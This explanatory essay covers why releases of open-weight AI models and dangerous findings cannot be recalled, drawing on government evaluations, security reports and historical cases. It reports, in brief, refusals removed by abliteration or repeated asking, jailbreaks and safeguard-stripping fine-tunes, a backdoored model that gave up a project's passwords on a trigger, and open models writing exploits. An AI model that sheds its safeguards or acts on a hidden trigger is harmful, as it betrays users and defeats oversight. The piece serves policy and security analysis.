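# The irreversible spread of AI model weights and dangerous knowledge

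## What it means that a release cannot be recalled

A company can offer its AI model to the public in two ways. It can provide hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers and answering requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Or it can publish the model as a file that anyone can download, copy, alter and run, as the Chinese developer Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A company that regrets offering hosted access can switch the model off, but one that regrets publishing the file has no way to get the copies back. Much the same is true of a published technique or the details of a security flaw, because people who have read them keep the knowledge.

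*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes both arrangements. To test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Center's staff sent questions to cloud services and got answers back. To test GLM-5.2, they downloaded it from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and ran it on their own servers without contacting Z.ai's service. Z.ai could not watch or stop those tests. For some tests, the staff used versions of the closed models that the public does not get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 needed no special version, because whoever runs the file decides what safeguards to put around it.

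The file consists of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 465*. A model is open-weight when anyone may download its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this is less than open source in the older sense, because many "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The difference hardly matters for recall, because a person with only the weights can still run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. Diffusion is the general word for the spread of a capability to more and more people, through routes such as release,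 theft, imitation and independent discovery.

### What a host can do after launch

Jack Clark argues that most ideas about AI policy assume one can intervene on the platforms of a small number of companies, and that this assumption fails once the weights of a model like Kimi K3 are released. His own company sells hosted models, which may influence his view, but government testers describe the loss in similar terms. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer of a closed model can do after launch and concludes that an open release forfeits these options "permanently".

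| Control | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider can scan requests for signs of misuse. | Requests never reach the developer. |
| Patch | The provider can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the new version. | The old version goes on working. Each holder chooses whether to replace it. |
| Restrict | The provider can check identities and keep some abilities for vetted customers. | Every holder has the whole model. Licence terms may forbid some uses, but they are hard to enforce. |
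| Suspend | The provider can ban a user. | The holder needs no account. |
| Withdraw | The provider can shut the model down for everyone. | The developer can delete its own download page. The copies remain. |

The right-hand column applies only to copies of the weights. A company that publishes weights can also run the same model as a service, where it keeps every control in the middle column, but anyone it bans from the service can download the weights instead.

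Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a released model keeps this training in its weights. But the training is weak protection against someone who has the weights. CAISI mentions abliteration, a way to remove a model's refusals. Its own tests of GLM-5.2 used only prompts, and it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

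Users can bypass the safeguards on hosted models too. In a 2024 report on widely available weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that users "jailbreak" closed models with clever prompts, and that some remove the safeguards by fine-tuning through the provider's own interface. Once someone publishes such a method, a host can block it for every user at once. A developer who has released the weights can only offer an improved version, and people can keep using the old one.

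The same report described the problem when open models were much weaker. NTIA wrote that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them or moderate their use. Its example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party can cut off the supply. The report also included a caveat from GitHub, the code-hosting company, that most of what people post online stays obscure, and a file becomes widely available only when people find it and share it. A developer who deletes an unnoticed model within an hour may well stop it from spreading, but a famous laboratory probably could not do the same on release day.

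In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, said that the standard for an open release was high, and added, "This one can't be deprecated." Companies routinely deprecate hosted models, which means retiring them from service. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, dates the release of gpt-oss-120b to 5 August, a little over three weeks after Altman's announcement.

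Many users want the permanence that worried Aidan Clark. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include a dependable base that no provider can change or retire, and the ability to run models privately without sending data back to the developer, which may matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank. Hugging Face even used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, takes this as a sign that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Neither disputes that the tool is permanent, but they disagree about who gains more from it.

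### One-way doors

Jeff Bezos popularised the name "one-way doors" for decisions of this kind. In his shareholder letter for 2015, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he described "Type 1" decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and said companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. "Type 2" decisions can be undone, so companies should make them quickly. Bezos was mainly complaining about large companies that treat Type 2 decisions like Type 1 decisions and grow timid. In the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he returned to reversible decisions, or two-way doors, and asked, "so what if you're wrong?" People who borrow the term "one-way door" to argue for caution about AI tend to leave out his advice on reversible decisions.

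A provider can mostly reverse a hosted launch by withdrawing the model, but users keep what they have already got from it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by the security firm Graphistry that GLM-5.2 may have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning trained on their outputs. The suggestion is unconfirmed, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If outputs can transfer capability from one model to another, shutting down the first does not fully undo the launch.

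Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published the results of joint tests. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits, and in one of ten runs it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders. The weights were not due for another four days, so Moonshot could still respond to such a finding by adding filters to its service or dropping the plan to publish. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can respond only on its own service.

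Under Bezos's definition, a release deserves slow deliberation when it is consequential as well as irreversible. A student's toy model also can't be recalled once its weights are released, but nobody needs to recall it. NTIA proposed to judge how consequential a release is by its marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, other technology and the open models already in circulation. The agency acknowledged that this test is difficult to apply, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that a model should have stayed closed may arrive only after its release.

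### A file, an idea and a working exploit

Weights are one of several things that can escape, and it helps to keep a file, an idea and a working capability apart.

The file of a model's weights contains everything the model learned, and people can copy it any number of times without loss. But not everyone who can download a large model has the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are designed for data centres. This barrier gets lower over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

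An idea, such as a training method or the location of a flaw in a program, needs no hardware and fits in a person's head, but using it takes skill. A working capability takes less skill to use. An exploit, for example, is code that uses a flaw to take over somebody's machine, and a criminal who buys one need not understand the flaw or own a model. It is also the shortest-lived of the three, because it stops working on any machine whose owner has installed the fix.

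All three turn up in an experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, using fixes for Firefox security flaws that were already public but had not yet shipped to users in an update. Until the update ships, anyone who reads such a fix can work out where the flaw is. GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, turned the fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The published fix supplied the idea, the downloadable weights supplied the skill, and the exploit was the weapon. An update protects everyone who installs it from that exploit, but copies of GLM-5.3 will be just as available when the next fix appears.

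### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured gap between open models and the best closed ones is a matter of months. Publishing a frontier model would therefore change more than if everyone could already download an equally good one, but less than if open models were years behind.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on that index by four months on average since January. That lag came to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months, or 7 points.

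In July 2026, AISI found that on hacking tasks GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was four months on 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, and seven months on simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. Its unpublished tests in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber tasks and one from six months earlier overall. It had previously judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In the most recent estimate, dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model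 on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

The gap in 2026 is about four months on Epoch's general index and longer on some other measures. It is harder to say whether the gap is closing, though AISI's two rounds of testing suggest that it is for cyber capabilities. Epoch's October figure is at the far end of AISI's range, but it comes from a different model and a different set of tests, so the two should not be read as a trend.

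These numbers measure how long an open model took to match an earlier closed model, not how far it trailed the best closed model of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with scores from one public index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The joint tests of Kimi K3 gave some reason to doubt that they would. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 and the Firefox exploits followed three months later. The two tests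 differ too much for a direct comparison, but the later result makes the earlier one less reassuring.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, and AISI presents it that way. Strategies of societal resilience go further. They assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and aim to make society able to withstand the harm. This seems a sensible response to releases that nobody could have prevented. It offers less guidance to a developer still deciding whether to release a model's weights, or a researcher deciding whether to publish a technique. They may find out that the defences were too weak only after release, when nobody can correct the mistake.

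## How model weights get out and why copies persist

Model weights usually become public when someone uploads them to Hugging Face. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) points out that such a platform can take the weights down, but that people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means.

One of those means is a mirror, a second copy on another website or a company's own server. The people who run mirrors need not know each other or deal with the developer. Another means is BitTorrent, the peer-to-peer system that Mistral used to release Mixtral. A BitTorrent link identifies a file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and the software uses the link to find anyone online who has pieces of that file. The first uploader can disconnect as soon as the others have all the pieces between them. Even if everyone stops sharing,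 one person who kept the full file can share it again later through the same link.

Copies can also change form through quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The smaller version usually performs a little worse. Its file also has a different fingerprint, so an automatic filter that matches the original's fingerprint will miss it.

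People also create descendants of a model by fine-tuning it for a new purpose or merging its weights with those of another model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe a chain in which someone alters a model or strips out its safeguards, others compress it or build it into a software agent, and the results go back online for the next person to modify. None of this requires the developer's help or knowledge. Toh and Jain conclude that we can learn little about a model's descendants from safety tests of the original. They want to keep the most capable models off public download sites, but they acknowledge that the number of descendants also shows how much innovation open release makes possible.

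Removing the original stops newcomers who would have looked there first, and it breaks software that fetches the model from that address. NTIA adds that a model's size matters for legal takedown requests, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But removing the original leaves the mirrors, compressed files and descendants in place.

Removal can also make the remaining copies less trustworthy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. Researchers at the firm ProjectDiscovery showed the risk by hiding a backdoor in a small model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When they ran the model in a coding tool, it handed over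 a project's passwords once the trigger appeared. If a developer takes down its official page, people who still want the model will get it from strangers, and they may have nothing left to check it against.

### Counting the copies

Hugging Face held about 2 million models by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Many of these entries are versions of one another. Toh and Jain say that a substantial share of models in public repositories descend from relatively few base releases.

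Download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people or organizations hold a copy of a model. A server that fetches the same model every morning can add hundreds of downloads and still be one holder, while a single download can supply a whole university. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses deduplicated internal data from Hugging Face's entire download history, which goes back to June 2020, because the public counters are less precise.

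*The ATOM Report* (2026) also tracks downloads, using monthly Hugging Face figures for six leading developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. It finds descendants through a tag that names the parent model, so it misses any descendant without the tag. It also leaves out descendants with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads in the compressed formats that people use to run models on their own machines. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of which models people build on, but the excluded copies are among the hardest cases for someone trying to find every copy. Hugging Face's figures also cannot include copies that people share elsewhere. None of these counts shows how many separate people and organisations hold the file, which is the number that matters for a recall.

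### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose a developer asks everyone who holds a copy of a model to delete it, and each of *n* holders does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is *pⁿ*. If there are 1,000 holders and each is 99% likely to comply, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten holders keep their copies.

| Number of holders | Chance that no copy survives if *p* = 0.99 | Chance that no copy survives if *p* = 0.999 |
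|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.00005 |

To have an even chance of success with 1,000 holders, the developer would need a compliance rate of about 99.93%, or one refusal in every 1,440 requests. Speed matters because, as the table shows, a recall might well work while ten people have the file but is close to hopeless once ten thousand do.

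The assumption of independence ignores many factors, some of which make complete deletion more likely and others less. Holders may act together, and if they all keep their copies with the same cloud company, a single decision by that company could delete every copy. If that has a 5% chance of happening, the probability of complete deletion is at least 5%, more than a thousand times what the formula gives. For an obscure file that has barely spread beyond its first host, linked deletions are probably a more accurate assumption than independent ones.

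Holders also differ in how likely they are to delete their copies, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. If they still decide independently, the chance of complete deletion is lower than if they all had the average probability of deleting. A single archivist who will never delete the file reduces that chance to zero. A famous model is likely to attract at least one such person, and some of its copies will be in countries where the developer has no legal means of forcing deletion.

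The formula also treats *n* as fixed, although anyone who still has a copy can upload it again and people who deleted theirs can download a new one. And it only covers whether a copy exists. A model that survives on one forgotten hard drive can't do much harm until somebody finds it, so an incomplete recall might still reduce use. But the recall wouldn't restore the developer's control, because the developer can't know where the last copies are.

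### Theft and leaks

Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. They are attractive to thieves because they contain the results of everything the developer spent on training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND says the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its sources concern Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

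RAND's main contribution was a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which people in the field still use. RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the money, skill and access behind them, and each level is the protection a company needs against the matching category. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at SL1 can fend off amateurs, SL3 is meant to hold against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is meant to hold against a state that has made the company a priority target. Attackers in each category can do everything the weaker ones can, so each level must also cover the threats from the levels below.

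To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They judged how feasible 38 kinds of attack on an average technology company would be for each category of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three weakest categories but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so the higher levels call for different defences, not just more of the same.

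These are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND suspected that its assessment was too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting only public cases would understate the danger. The experts also agreed that insiders are a significant risk, because defenses against outsiders don't stop an employee or contractor who has legitimate access to the weights.

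The size of the weights helps the defender. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a company's security team can watch for unusually large transfers out of its network. Most employees also don't need to read the full file to do their work, so the company can let them use the model through interfaces that make copying difficult.

### What laboratories have done

Companies rarely say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security* guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on some SL4 measures. The speaker stressed that none of this is public, and the talk is undated, so the guess is weak evidence about late 2026.

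Companies' promises are better documented. By August 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set out how a developer will test its models for severe risks and which security measures it will take in response. Anthropic, one of the twelve, said in spring 2025 that it would add new security protections before releasing any model that could help a state programme of moderate means develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The company had also built an in-house security team and planned to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices.

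In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to raise its safety and security standards first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder for hackers to steal. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, began replacing outside software with its own, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures voluntary first steps towards rules he wants legislators to adopt.

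The company gave up six weeks at the frontier to improve security, and Scripps News quotes Amodei as calling the resulting delays "costly". This makes the announcement more credible than a promise would be, but outsiders still can't tell from it how safe the weights now are. The 18,000 flaws could be anything from trivial settings to serious vulnerabilities, and all of them were there while the company was already training and running frontier models. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI-assisted searches for flaws are finding across the industry. If so, other laboratories that have not searched as hard probably have thousands left to fix.

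### What distillation copies

Others can copy some of a model's abilities even if the company keeps its weights secure, because anyone with an account can collect answers for training another model, a process called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns against Claude. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and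 the use of software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, reported these claims as allegations and linked them to a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, corroboration by other firms. Outsiders can't inspect most of that evidence. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims, since it competes with the three developers and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

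Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, and it would be rash to credit a model's abilities to them without knowing what else went into its training. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no figure. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but does not give them models as good as the American ones or better.

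A distiller collects a model's answers to a set of questions and trains a different set of weights to behave in a similar way, without ever seeing the original weights. It still needs a capable model to start from and chips for the training. Abilities that the questions don't cover may not carry over, whereas a stolen weights file contains all of them.

Distilled models tend to lack the original's safeguards. Some of a hosted model's protection comes from separate filters on the provider's servers, which a distiller doesn't get by copying the model's answers. The model's own refusals do appear in its outputs, so a distiller could pass them on, but a company that wants coding skill has little reason to collect them. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This seems plausible in general, though how well developers protect their own models may vary.

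By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A campaign the size of MiniMax's would still yield 1.3 million exchanges after a 90% cut, or 130,000 after a 99% cut. In the same post, Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Graphistry had only suggested something similar about GLM-5.2, whereas this accusation came from one of the American developers. Better defences reduce what distillers can collect in future, but they can't remove what a finished model has already learned.

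### How long closed weights stay closed

A developer that has kept its weights private can still delete them. If it controls all five existing copies and each deletion is 99% certain to succeed, the chance of removing every copy is about 95%. This works only while nobody else has a copy, so the developer has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model matters.

Small yearly risks of theft add up, as small rates of refusal do. A model with a 5% chance of being stolen each year has a 77% chance of remaining secure for five years. At 10% a year, the chance drops to 59%. These rates are illustrative. Nobody outside the companies can supply real ones, and the companies may not know them either. RAND notes that most advanced attackers who get into a network stay there for years before anyone discovers them, so a laboratory might not know that its weights had already been stolen.

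Five years may be longer than necessary. If anyone can download an equally capable model after six months, a theft in the seventh month adds little to what people can already do. The measured lags between closed and open models range from four to eight months, so security would typically have to hold for less than a year. It would have to hold longer when a closed model has a jump in capability that open developers are slow to match, and thieves would want those weights most.

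Thieves also may not release the weights they steal. A criminal group might sell the file or post it online, but an intelligence agency would probably keep it to itself. This limits diffusion, though a country that the agency targets with the model may be no safer. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces and security services. A model that a government stole and kept secret could be similarly dangerous. Secret copies can also leak, as happened with the US National Security Agency's EternalBlue exploit.

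Closed weights can get out without anyone deciding to release them, and this is as irreversible as publishing them. Anthropic's restricted clusters address this risk for the weights. According to Mathur, the company also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. That will be harder because, as a later RAND report explains, a company can gather its weights in one place and lock them up, whereas the insights behind them are scattered across code, documents, messages and the knowledge of its staff.

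## How published techniques and dangerous findings spread

People can discover an algorithmic secret independently, so guarding it in one place doesn't stop others from finding it. Model weights don't have this weakness because nobody will arrive at the same trillions of numbers by accident, so every copy comes from the original.

In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, found a practical way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ classified the work, but four years later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found essentially the same method and published it. It became known as RSA, after their initials. By the time GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work in 1997, websites were already using RSA to protect online purchases.

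A hint that a secret technique exists can help others find it much sooner. Much research effort goes into approaches that fail, and people keep looking for longer when they know a problem has a solution. Suppose five independent outside groups each have a 20% chance per year of finding the technique. The chance that none of them finds it is 33% after one year and 11% after two. If news that the technique exists leads each group to work harder and doubles its yearly chance to 40%, the chance that none finds it in the first year falls to 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an announcement can greatly shorten the time a technique stays secret, even if it gives away no details.

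Something like this may have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, but described the training only in outline and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published comparable models in the same week and described how they had trained them. Both may already have been working on such models, so it is hard to say how much they owed to OpenAI's demonstration beyond the knowledge that the approach worked.

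### Data, ideas, attention and templates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms usually used for such cases in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm directly or help someone cause it. Several of his categories are based on the form in which the information spreads.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the fact that a child's presents are in the blue suitcase on top of the wardrobe. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details, as when the child realises that parents buy presents weeks ahead and hide them in the house. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to something people already know about. The child has walked past the spare room every day, but it becomes interesting when her father announces that nobody may go in there this week. A template hazard comes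 from an example to copy, as when she watches her older brother peel back the tape on one parcel, look inside and stick it down again.

The distinction matters because redaction works best on data. An editor can cut a table of measurements from a paper, but the title alone may reveal an idea. Attention hazards are harder to warn about, because the warning itself can create them. In 2001, Wall Street Journal reporters obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul. According to a 1999 memo on it, attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept worrying in public about how easy they were to make.

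### Fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that uranium atoms could split, which they published in January. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was then in New York, understood that if a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep measurements of these neutrons out of the journals, where German scientists would read them.

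The historian Spencer Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to try the same experiment, and raised the possibility of not publishing. He promised to cable if physicists in America reached an agreement. No cable came, and on 18 March the Paris group published its result in *Nature*. Two teams at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had similar results and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

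At the end of March Szilard and his allies tried again with a definite proposal to withhold results, which British physicists were willing to support. The Paris group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since American newspapers had already reported related work. The Columbia teams then published their papers, and the Paris group published further measurements in April. One group's refusal had ended everyone else's silence, a pattern that Bostrom and others later named the unilateralist's curse.

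Late that month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about possible uses of uranium. The French papers probably helped prompt the letters, but Hahn had made his discovery in Germany, and any good laboratory could have made the measurement. Teams in Paris and New York had made it within weeks of each other.

The French changed their position when war broke out. In October 1939 Joliot's group deposited its latest work in a sealed envelope with the Academy of Sciences in Paris instead of publishing it. In America, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the National Research Council in 1940. Journal editors sent it papers that might have military uses, and it asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Authors who agreed kept credit for their discoveries, because the journal recorded when each paper arrived and could print it after the war. Fermi's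 group had already withheld its measurements on graphite, a candidate material for reactors. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on another possible source of nuclear fuel until 1946.

This voluntary arrangement held. The last serious lapse came in June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on a new element and British scientists protested. By then most of the important physicists were on the same side of a war, and editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing to Breit's committee. Szilard had sought the same result in peacetime by sending letters and telegrams to colleagues who were competing to publish first.

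German physicists had to study graphite for themselves, reached a different conclusion from Fermi's and turned to another material. Historians still disagree about how much this set back the German project, which was short of resources in any case. The lack of publications also revealed that there was something to hide. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed while reading journals in a library that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies obtained far more information than Flyorov could infer from the journals.

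### Bird flu, 2011–12

In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu research, the main finding was public before anyone tried to withhold the data. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had related results. Both groups had American public funding. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

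The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before asked for such a redaction. The journals were willing to consider it if the government created a way to give the full papers to researchers with a legitimate need. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

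Nobody managed to create the sharing system. Officials would have had to decide who counted as a legitimate researcher in dozens of countries, and American laws on exports and on public access to government records were also obstacles. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Many of them thought that people monitoring the virus in birds needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain.

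The board met again at the end of March, with revised manuscripts and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers made the risks look smaller than the early publicity had suggested. The government had also just issued a policy for identifying such research earlier. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had biased the agenda towards publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad, and he did so under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

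The attempt to withhold the methods therefore delayed their publication by a few months. Reviewers and colleagues already had the manuscripts by then, and the attempt turned a specialist finding into world news. People who might never have opened a virology journal learned that the result was possible and that experts found the method alarming. The board may still have been right to ask for the redaction. If the sharing system had already existed, the board could have judged the redaction on its merits, without also having to consider whether it was feasible.

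### When publication favours the attacker

The H5N1 board had to weigh how much publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, explained how to do this for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They were responding to a debate in which many AI researchers had borrowed the argument for openness from software security.

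In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the program's maker in private, allows a set period for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. Publishing makes sense because attackers may well have found the flaw already, and a deadline pushes reluctant companies to act. Most importantly, the company can usually send a fix to every user.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask how far those reasons apply to AI research. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers or defenders are better able to use it. The second question depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions do not convey. For defenders, they also ask how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The answers are quite different for a browser flaw and an AI technique for imitating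 voices.

| Factor | Flaw in a browser | Technique for imitating voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite possibly, since many of them search the same code. | It depends on how much special equipment and data the research needed. |
| Who can use it? | Skilled attackers, and the engineers who maintain the browser. | Anyone, once somebody turns it into a simple tool. |
| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, and the maker has a clear duty to act. | Perhaps, but no single organisation is responsible. |
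| Does a good defence exist? | Usually: the maker can correct the code. | Only in part: detectors make mistakes, and people must learn to distrust a familiar voice. |
| How does the defence spread? | Through an automatic update. | Slowly, through banks, families and courts. |

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication often favours defence in software, but that nobody can assume the same for AI. They do not claim that AI researchers should generally withhold their findings. Their framework covers only misuse, so anyone deciding whether to publish must still weigh the ordinary benefits of science.

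A fair objection to secrecy is that AI methods are easy to rediscover, so withholding them mostly handicaps honest researchers. This objection applies most to small improvements that many laboratories are pursuing at once, and less to a surprising result that nobody else was looking for. Even for such a result, secrecy only delays rediscovery, and the benefit depends on how defenders use the time.

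A published way to get past a model's refusals resembles an ordinary software flaw as long as the model stays on its developer's servers. The comparison no longer holds once people have downloaded the weights, because no fix can reach every copy.

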